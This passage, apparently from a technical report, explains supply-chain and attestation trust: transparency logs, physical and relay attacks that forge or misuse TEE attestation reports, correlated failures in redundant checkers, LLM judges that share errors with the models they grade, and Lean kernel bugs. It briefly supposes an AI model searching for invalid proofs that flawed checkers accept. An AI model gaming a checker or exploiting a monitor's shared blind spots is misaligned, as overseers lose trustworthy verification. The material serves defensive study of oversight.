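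GNU Mes, a small C compiler, is one of the intermediate stages. Its developers want to help build an entire operating system from source code, and version 0.22 helped halve the unreadable compiled code that GNU Guix needs as a starting point. They also applied diverse double-compiling to Mes on three versions of Linux, with three major versions of GCC, and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomes the result but considers the added confidence limited, because an attack on GCC could have affected all three tests. The developers later repeated the test with a different compiler.

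According to the February report from Reproducible Builds, Laurent Huberdeau's compiler, pnut, can build itself from readable source code with any standard shell. A shell is the program that interprets typed commands on Unix-like systems. It is too large to check by hand, but many shells exist, so a tester can run the build on several and compare the results.

All these methods depend on the processor that runs them. Wheeler suggests applying diverse double-compiling to hardware as well, but it is much harder to check that two chips are identical than to check two files. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a malicious circuit that one employee at a chip factory could add and that could be as small as a single logic gate. X-ray methods that can map a whole chip without damaging it may eventually help find such changes.

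### Transparency logs

Suppose a supplier publishes source code and a matching program, and outsiders confirm that the build is reproducible. The supplier could still send one customer a version with a backdoor, along with a validly signed reference value for it. The customer's verifier would accept that version, and nobody else would see it. An attacker who stole the supplier's signing key could do the same without the supplier's knowledge.

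A transparency log makes it difficult for a supplier to secretly give one customer a different reference value. The log is a public list of reference values, and its operator can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. The supplier submits every signed value to the log, and customers' verifiers reject any value that is not there. To deceive one customer, the supplier has to publish the special value where everyone can see it. Other people, called monitors, watch the log for unexpected entries, such as two different hashes for the same release. The supplier can also look for entries that it did not make.

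Verifiers do not need to download the whole log. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ be the hashes of four entries. The operator combines them in pairs and signs the final value, called the root:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The verifier hashes the entry to get h₃, hashes h₃ with h₄, hashes H(h₁, h₂) with the result, and checks that the final hash equals the signed root. Each additional level of pairs doubles the log's capacity and adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that a newer root still includes all the earlier entries, in the same order.

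A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for the targeted customer and one for everyone else. The two logs would have different roots, so the customer could discover the deception by comparing roots with other people. Some systems give this task to independent witnesses, who sign a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they saw. Verifiers then reject roots that too few witnesses have signed.

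Browsers already depend on a similar system, Certificate Transparency, to expose certificates that authorities should not have issued. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google keeps a log of system images for Pixel phones, and logs also cover modules for the Go programming language. Server firmware manufacturers had not adopted the practice by April 2026.

A log operator records a value without judging whether the software behind it is safe. A backdoored release can therefore enter the log, pass every customer's check and run on their machines before anyone notices. Monitors can rebuild the release if it is reproducible and its source code is public. Otherwise they have just a hash, from which they may learn only that an unexplained release exists. Verifiers could wait for a monitor's approval before accepting a new value, but this would also delay urgent security fixes. Once somebody finds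 a bad release, the supplier cannot deny having signed it, but customers still have to remove it and their verifiers have to stop accepting its hash.

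## How a valid attestation report can mislead

Suppose a hospital rents a protected virtual machine to analyse patient records. The machine returns an attestation report whose signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, and the measurement matches a reference value that outsiders have reproduced from public source code. The hospital then sends the records, assuming that only a genuine processor could have signed the report, that this processor is in the machine at the other end of the connection, and that the machine is still running the measured software as intended. Any of these assumptions can be false even when every check has passed.

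### Reports signed with a stolen key

The EPYC Milan attack obtained signing secrets through a flaw in one generation of AMD processors. In autumn 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private firm extracted attestation keys from Intel servers through a physical attack that works on several generations. On 30 September they disclosed WireTap, which worked against SGX on servers with the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the attack to DDR5 servers, including those with TDX.

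Both attacks used an interposer, a device fitted between the processor and its memory. The data passing through it is encrypted, but the same data at the same memory address always gives the same encrypted result, and these repetitions leak information.

*Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000 using second-hand parts. Earlier work had cited about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap took less than 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

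The Intel machines in the TEE.fail experiments had the trust status "UpToDate", the highest that Intel's attestation system gives. With a key from one of them, the researchers could sign a report for any software on any computer, even one with no protection. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's standard verification at the highest level of trust.

They also tested systems that people use. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, relies on TDX to hide the transactions from its server operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could obtain BuilderNet's configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of other people without detection. In the WireTap experiments, the researchers used a forged report to join a test version of another blockchain, Secret Network, and received the secret seed its members share.

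The team also defeated attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which run many AI models. With a forged Intel report for their machine, they could present an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, without TEE protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a protected virtual machine. This exposes the customer's secrets but does not reveal the processor's own attestation key, which would let an attacker forge reports.

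Bayes' rule, used earlier for a compromised machine's reply, shows why the low price matters. Let D mean that the operator is dishonest and runs the software unprotected, and let v be a valid report. An honest operator's machine always returns v, and a dishonest operator can produce it with probability q. The odds of dishonesty after a valid report are then

P(D | v) / P(not D | v) = q × P(D) / P(not D).

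Suppose a customer thinks that 1 in 20 operators is dishonest. If only 1 in 100 dishonest operators could forge an attestation report, a valid report lowers the chance that the operator is dishonest to about 1 in 1,900. If nearly all of them could, the chance stays close to 1 in 20. The second case may be much closer to reality for operators who have $1,000 and a suitable server.

### What Intel and AMD promise

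Neither company treats these attacks as flaws in its products. Intel (2025) says WireTap and a related attack, Battering RAM, fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE). It notes that it published this limit in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

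This is a reasonable position for servers in a well-guarded building. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so an outsider cannot easily get in and attach a device. A report from an up-to-date machine there is still good evidence that the machine is protected from remote intruders, other customers, and administrators who can control the software but not touch the hardware.

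An ordinary report does not show where the machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and an engineer at Ritual notes that anyone can run it at home on a TDX server. The report from that server looks exactly like one from Google's data centre, because it contains no signature that ties the processor to Google.

Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks admit anyone who presents a valid report, wherever their server is. The chip makers rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, but in these networks the operator may be the attacker. The researchers write, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

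### A genuine report from another machine

In a relay attack, an attacker can mislead the hospital without stealing an attestation key. The hospital connects to the attacker's machine, believing it is the protected one. When the hospital sends a nonce and asks for a report, the attacker forwards the request to a genuine protected machine and returns its report. The signature, measurement and nonce are all correct. The nonce shows that the report is fresh, but not that it came from the machine that will receive the patient records.

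To prevent this, designers try to tie the report to the encrypted connection. Most internet connections use a protocol called TLS, which begins with an exchange of messages called the handshake. The client and server choose random secrets, x and y, and send each other the public values gˣ and gʸ. Each can then calculate the shared secret gˣʸ and derive the encryption keys from it, but an eavesdropper who sees only the public values cannot feasibly do so. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report, in many designs during the handshake.

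A report has a field where the software inside the TEE can put data of its own. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven choices for this field. Four are single values:

- the nonce that TLS already includes in the client's first message
- a separate nonce for attestation
- a value calculated from the client's first message
- the server's public key

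The other three combine some of these values. The researchers described each design to ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They wanted a guarantee that if a client accepts a report e on a connection with secret s, and the server issued e on a connection with secret t, then

s = t.

This guarantee fails in a relay because the client shares s with the attacker, while the genuine server has a different secret, t. The researchers defined three levels of the guarantee. At the weakest level, s and t are the shared secrets gˣʸ; at the next, they are keys that protect part of the handshake; and at the strongest, they are the keys that protect the client's data. None of the seven designs achieved even the weakest level.

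### How serious is the relay flaw?

The attacks require different kinds of access. An attacker can directly relay a report tied only to a nonce. If the report includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, because the server must use it during the handshake. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists physical access and attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour as ways to get this key.

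This condition makes the finding less alarming than "none of seven worked" might suggest, because an attacker who can take a key out of a protected machine may be able to take the patient records from it too. But a key can also be exposed if software outside the TEE supplied it or a faulty random-number generator made it predictable. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw that made some Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, but does not show that this flaw compromised any attested TLS product.

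Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that researchers broke one way of tying attestation to a connection, not the hardware root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the distinction is correct. The processor measured the right software and signed a true report, but the client was wrong about which machine it was talking to.

Conventional reviews can miss this kind of mistake. The security company Trail of Bits assessed Meta's version without using formal methods such as ProVerif, and *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that its reviewers did not find the relay attacks.

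### Affected products and repairs

The researchers first informed a vendor on 7 October 2025. Cocos AI, which makes a system for running AI on confidential data, publicly acknowledged the problem in February 2026 and published an advisory in March. The vulnerability received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. NVD's entry mentioned no patch at the time, but a later analysis, *CVE 2026 33697* (2026), lists only versions before 0.9.0 as affected.

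Other projects responded over the summer. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its sample implementation in July, and a proposed internet standard was withdrawn a day later. In September, Privasys stopped performing attestation during the handshake in two of its software libraries. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026), published in October, describes a critical flaw in another Privasys product and lists the versions that no longer have it.

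Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, published its advisory on 29 July. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) implies that version 1.16.0 fixed the problem. However, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast vulnerable in their September draft, along with Meta's system. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which Meta uses for WhatsApp.

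The researchers recommend sending the report after the handshake, when both ends can derive a value, K, from the connection's shared secret. The software inside the TEE puts a hash of K in the report, and the client compares it with a hash of its own K. If an attacker relays the report, the client's connection and the genuine server's connection have different values of K, so the hashes don't match. Stealing the server's private key no longer helps the attacker, because the measured software will put only the hash for its own connection in the report.

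Some newer proposals take different approaches:

- *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts a hash of gʸ, the server's one-time public value, in the report. The client recalculates the hash from its own handshake. Existing applications can use this without modification. Sardar and colleagues maintain that only a shared secret can prevent relaying, and gʸ is public, so the design also has to check that gʸ belongs to a live connection inside the protected machine.
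- *PRA-TLS* (2026) has two protected programs derive a key from the processor they run on. One uses its key to encrypt the verifier's nonce, and the other tries to decrypt it. They get the same key only if they are on the same machine, so decryption fails if the request went elsewhere.

### Changes after the measurement

Even a report from the right machine describes the machine only as it was when measured. Attestation lets a program's owner verify the program's initial state (Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues, 2025), but by the time the hospital sends its records, somebody may have started another program or broken into the approved one. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

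Linux can narrow the gap with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that keeps taking measurements while the system runs. Before a program starts, IMA hashes its file, adds the hash to a log and extends register 10 of the TPM. It can do the same for libraries and additions to the kernel. If someone alters a file and runs it again, IMA measures the new version. A verifier can replay the log and compare each entry with a list of approved files. IMA can also block files that lack an approved signature, which extends secure boot's rule to a running system.

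The toy hash from the section on measured boot, H(a, b) = (10a + 7b + 3) mod 97, shows what this catches. Suppose the register starts at 0, the approved web server's file has the measurement 11, and an intruder's program has the measurement 50:

| Event | Register |
|---|---|
| The web server starts | H(0, 11) = 80 |
| The intruder runs a new program | H(80, 50) = 1153 mod 97 = 86 |
| The intruder deletes that program | Still 86 |

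The intruder cannot remove the evidence without restarting the machine. But suppose the intruder instead sends the web server a request that exploits a flaw and takes control of the running program in memory. No new file runs, so IMA measures nothing and the register stays at 80. The verifier receives the same report as it would if the web server had not been compromised.

IMA also depends on its configuration. When a Python program runs, for example, the file being executed is the Python interpreter, so IMA may not measure the script unless its rules cover files that programs only read. An intruder who takes over the kernel can stop IMA from recording anything further, although the earlier entries remain in the TPM. Thomas and colleagues' kernel inspector can find some changes in memory that IMA misses, but it too depends on the kernel.

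In protected virtual machines, Intel's TDX can hold these later measurements in its own registers, while AMD's SEV-SNP needs a virtual TPM for them. Arm has designed registers similar to Intel's, but Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues wrote in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that they knew of no commodity hardware that contained them.

### Inputs that nobody checked

Even the launch measurement can omit something that can change how the machine behaves. The host computer gives each virtual machine a set of tables describing its hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the virtual machine's kernel runs. The BadAML attack, published in 2025, used such tables to read and alter protected memory. Edgeless Systems reproduced it on a server with SEV-SNP.

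Intel's firmware can measure the tables, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes no signed reference values for them. A customer could therefore see a measurement but not be able to tell whether the tables were harmless. Publishing the firmware's source code would not solve this, because a dishonest host could leave the firmware unchanged and put malicious code in the tables.

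### Asking again

A verifier can also request a report every T minutes. An unapproved program that IMA has measured can then run for at most T minutes before the next report reveals it. If a server handles 1,000 records a minute and reports every ten minutes, up to 10,000 records may be at risk. More frequent reports reduce that number, but they won't detect the intruder who took over the web server in memory, because every report will show 80.

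*Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) observes that many organisations admit a server to their network once and then keep trusting it whatever happens to it. Restarting the server removes an intruder who exists only in memory, and a measured restart returns the server to a known state. However, if the web server still has the flaw that let the intruder in, the intruder can send the same malicious request and take it over again.

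Long connections need repeated reports too, which Sardar and colleagues give as another reason not to perform attestation during the handshake. Most applications will need later reports anyway, so they could request the first one immediately after the handshake and avoid a second mechanism.

### Remedies and trust in the data centre

Tying reports to the connection's shared secret addresses relays without asking the customer to trust anybody new. The main remedies for physical attacks are different:

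| Remedy | What it can exclude | Does the customer have to trust the data-centre operator? |
|---|---|---|
| List of known processors | Keys stolen from processors that are not on the list | Yes, to keep attackers away from the listed processors |
| Proof of Cloud | Machines outside an approved data centre | Yes, to protect its buildings and certify its hardware honestly |
| Stronger memory encryption | Attacks on the connection between processor and memory | Less than now, but only with new processors |

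A list of approved processors, like the one proposed after an earlier attack on AMD's chips, would also work for Intel's, because a forged report still identifies the processor whose key signed it. The list would not stop reports forged with a key stolen from an approved processor. WireTap recommended that blockchain networks stop admitting arbitrary machines. Every network that published a response to the attacks either already had extra admission controls or added them.

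Intel has designed a standard way to make such lists, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, and the verifier checks this endorsement alongside the attestation report. If the operator resets the processor's identity after a theft, reports under the old identity no longer match a current endorsement. The engineer at Ritual considers the scheme the most important near-term development, but wrote that the tools were not yet available and that nobody had announced an equivalent for SEV-SNP.

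One of two related projects called "Proof of Cloud" is a registry backed by several blockchain companies. So far, people inspect individual processors to confirm that they belong to a particular provider, which is slow and hard to scale. The registry's organisers plan to add cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring.

The other project is the design by Rezabek and colleagues, which the registry's organisers want to use for those cryptographic checks. It combines two reports, one from the processor and one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. In the stronger version, the customer rents a whole physical server:

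1. As the server starts, the processor uses a dynamic root of trust to record the host software in the physical TPM.
2. A virtual TPM receives its signing key only if those measurements are correct.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of that key in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier checks that the key, the measurements and both signatures agree.

The researchers built this on Google Cloud with Intel's TDX and proved that, under their assumptions, a dishonest host cannot combine reports from two machines. In the version for ordinary cloud machines, the provider runs the virtual TPM, so the link depends more on the provider's honesty.

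Both versions explicitly assume that the provider won't tamper with its hardware. The researchers consider this reasonable because exposure would cost a large provider far more than it could gain from an attack. Their proof also assumes that nobody can forge a processor's signature, so it doesn't cover an operator who has stolen a key from a processor elsewhere and can use it to forge a report with any values. To rule out such a forgery, a verifier would also need to know which processors the provider owns.

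*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, and also presents this as a defence against relays. If nobody can physically attack a machine, its connection key can't be extracted that way, but the key could still leak through a software flaw.

With better memory encryption, verifiers would not need to ask who owns a machine or where it is. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not produce the repeated ciphertext that WireTap and TEE.fail exploited, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection to support a terabyte on servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors. Some recent Xeons have an optional mode that detects altered data, and Intel recommends using it to defend against attacks like Battering RAM.

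A system that detects altered data can still be attacked if its memory can return an old value. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed a small device that makes a server's memory discard new data, so the processor reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. With this device, the researchers could interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors and forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. A full repair would have to prevent repetitions that reveal information, detect changes and confirm that data is current, all at the speed and size that servers need.

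Until then, the practical remedies depend on the data centre. One reader of the Ritual engineer's post asked whether this meant that TEEs don't work and people should just trust Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The engineer replied that the report still covers the software, while the provider's endorsement covers physical possession, which the report omits. Customers therefore have to trust the provider with less than they would without a TEE. An administrator might copy ordinary memory with a few commands, but attaching a device to a guarded server requires equipment and access, and probably several colleagues who keep quiet.

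Even this narrower trust may be too much for a customer who fears the provider or a government with power over it. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. A provider under such pressure still controls the networks, firmware updates and host software around the protected machine. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to build hardware that needs no endorser, but expects its signing chip alone to take four years.

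## Independent checkers and shared failures

Many of the defences described so far add a second check in case the first one misses something. Wheeler's method compares two compilers, transparency logs can require several witnesses, and Proof of Cloud combines a processor's report with a TPM's. The value of a second check depends on how often both checks miss the same fault.

### The arithmetic of common causes

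Suppose each of two checks misses a fault with probability p. If the misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². For p = 0.01, that is one fault in 10,000.

Now suppose that a share b of each check's misses has a cause that defeats both checks, such as a mistake in the specification that both designers worked from. This cause lets a fault through with probability bp. Each check also has other misses, with probability (1 − b)p, and these coincide only by chance. The total is approximately

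P(both miss) = bp + (1 − b)²p².

For p = 0.01, the results are:

| Share of misses with a common cause (b) | Probability that both checks miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | Same |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times as high |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 11 times as high |
| 0.5 | 0.00503 | 50 times as high |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times as high, so the second check adds nothing |

At b = 0.1, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. Adding a third check with the same weakness lowers the probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Halving b instead, while keeping two checks, lowers it to 0.00059.

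### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software through N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways turned its signals red if two programs disagreed.

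*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

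Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 in 100 inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared at both universities.

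Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the technique, and several former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the program was too small, that the students had followed no disciplined method, and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They noted that the critics' own experiments had also used students and small programs. The critics had also counted identical faults instead of simultaneous failures, even though seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code could make two programs fail on the same input. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also showed that the programs did not fail independently.

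Another objection, from one critic, was that two programs should count as failing together only if they give similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system without a usable majority has failed anyway. That is true of a system that must keep an aircraft flying, but the objection is stronger when the second program is there to detect errors. The railway system only had to turn its signals red when the programs disagreed, and two different wrong answers would have triggered that.

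In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a vote among three programs failed on about 40 per million. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 per million. Voting still improved reliability considerably, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming was useless.

Testing cannot show whether failures are independent in the most critical systems. For some aircraft systems, the US aviation regulator's standard in practice allows at most one failure in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

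### When one AI model checks another

AI has made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with writing several versions of a program from one specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Developers also routinely use one language model to judge another's answers, which works best if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. For the 349 models on the other leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company tended to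 share more errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, and they show how often comparing the two answers would fail to reveal the error. They are therefore not values of b. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, less accurate models got grades that were too high, because mistakes they shared with the grading model were marked as correct. More accurate models got grades that were too low, because their correct answers were marked as wrong wherever the grading model had made a mistake.

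*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's free-text answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent correct against 41. Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A comparison of 130 models also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The paper measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and it does not claim to have shown that similarity causes the bias.

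Using more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

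Problems with definite answers show a similar pattern. Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 cases, a few mistakes in the answer key could change that result considerably.

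Choosing models from different companies is an obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it made little difference. They had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. If the models wrongly accept false statements with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then both accept the same false statement with probability

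p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

For p₁ = p₂ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this gives 0.00109, almost the same as the common-cause formula with b = 0.1. In the experiments, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only a little lower for different families, 8.9 per cent instead of 9.8, and it was slightly higher when the models' judgements were read in another way. A checker from another family may make more errors of its own, which cancels the benefit of the lower correlation.

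Gorbett and colleagues also tried a check that does not depend on another model's knowledge. They asked each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and nobody needs to know which to see this. The check cannot detect a model that consistently gets the pair the wrong way round. (Repeating a model's computation on other hardware, which a later section covers, doesn't detect such mistakes either, because an honest repetition reproduces them.)

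### Watchdogs

A checker is less likely to share a system's faults if it does a much simpler job in a different way. A watchdog timer is a small circuit that counts down and restarts a computer when it reaches zero. Working software resets the count at regular intervals. If the software freezes, the count runs out and the computer restarts. The timer runs none of the computer's software, so a bug in that software cannot also be in the timer.

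A watchdog timer and the software it monitors may still share hardware. If the timer counts the ticks of the processor's clock and that clock stops, the software and the countdown freeze together and the restart never happens. Engineers therefore give the timer its own clock. The software can get stuck in a loop that includes the instruction to reset the timer, so some watchdogs also restart the computer if a reset arrives too early.

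Because the timer is so simple, it can detect only that the software has stopped sending resets on schedule, not that the software's answers are wrong.

### Paper ballots and software independence

Elections need a check on the result itself, and the people running the election may not trust the software that counts the votes. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a requirement called software independence. A voting system meets this requirement if an unnoticed software fault, whether a mistake or deliberate tampering, cannot change who wins without leaving evidence that could reveal the change.

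Paper ballots are the usual way to meet this requirement. Software cannot alter a mark that a voter has made by hand. Officials can count the votes by machine and then check the result against the paper. They don't need to establish which software the machine ran, so a forged attestation report could not hide a wrong result from them.

Counting every ballot by hand is slow, so officials can use a risk-limiting audit, which examines a random sample. Its risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will approve a wrong winner. Suppose there are two candidates, the machines report that Alice won with 60 per cent of the vote, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. One kind of audit works like this:

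1. The score starts at 1.
2. Officials draw a ballot at random. If it is for Alice, they multiply the score by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. If it is for the other candidate, they multiply it by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.
3. They repeat this until the score reaches 1 / 0.05 = 20, and then confirm the result.
4. If the score is still too low after a large sample, they count all the ballots by hand.

If Alice did not win, at most half of the ballots are for her. The average multiplier is then at most 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. A positive score that starts at 1 and behaves this way has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If Alice really got 60 per cent, the score takes about 150 ballots on average to reach 20, however many people voted, and closer elections need larger samples.

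The audit replaces trust in the counting software with trust in the paper and in the people who look after it. Officials have to keep anyone from adding, removing or replacing ballots. If a machine prints the ballots, voters also have to check them before casting them, because the audit can't detect a vote that was printed wrong.

### Small proof-checking kernels

Mathematics allows an even stronger separation between the system that finds an answer and the one that checks it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write theorems and proofs as code. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean is appealing because no researcher can personally check every result, and it reduces the need for repeated manual checking.

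A small part of Lean, called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), checks the finished proof and accepts it only if each step follows from a fixed set of logical rules. Finding a proof may take a mathematician years or an AI model enormous amounts of computation, but the check does not depend on how the proof was found. If the model makes a mistake, the kernel normally rejects the proof rather than accepting a false theorem. According to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), people can also export proofs and check them with separately written programs.

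The kernel is Lean's root of trust, and it can contain mistakes too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and a separate checker called nanoda both accepted the disproof, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* But the proof was invalid and exploited a flaw in the kernel. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving a report on 28 July, according to their account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

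Nanoda had a different flaw, and a single proof could exploit both (Lean, 2026). The common-cause formula applies only to accidental faults, so it does not cover this case. Two checkers with unrelated flaws will rarely fail on the same proof by chance, but a person can write an invalid proof that both accept, and an AI model searching for anything the checkers accept might find one.

A second checker still helps, because an attacker has to find a flaw in each one. Lean's release notes list other kernel flaws that could have let a false proof through unless somebody also ran a checker like nanoda. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a checker for Lean written in Lean, along with work toward a proof that the checker is correct. That work has already exposed one flaw that could have let Lean accept a false theorem.

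### What the kernel leaves to people

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that the company warned of possible errors in results without computer-checked proofs. About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. If someone had tried to write the faulty argument in Lean, Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

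The kernel establishes that a proof supports the theorem as written in Lean, but a person may have meant something else. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write it in Lean as

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

This statement is false because Lean's ℕ includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is easy to miss, but the author would discover it when no proof worked.

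A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author also added the condition a < 0. No number in ℕ is negative, so the statement would be true because it covered no cases. The kernel would correctly accept a very short proof, but that proof would not establish Fermat's theorem.

Some of OpenAI's Lean code proves less than its paper claims. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, so a reader who assumed it did would be drawing a false conclusion from a valid proof.

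To rely on the kernel's result, a reader also has to run the check or trust somebody who has. Running it can require a powerful machine. Xena's author could not check Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on an ordinary computer, but succeeded on a machine lent by Anthropic with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena also recommends isolating AI-written code before running it, because the code could delete the user's files.

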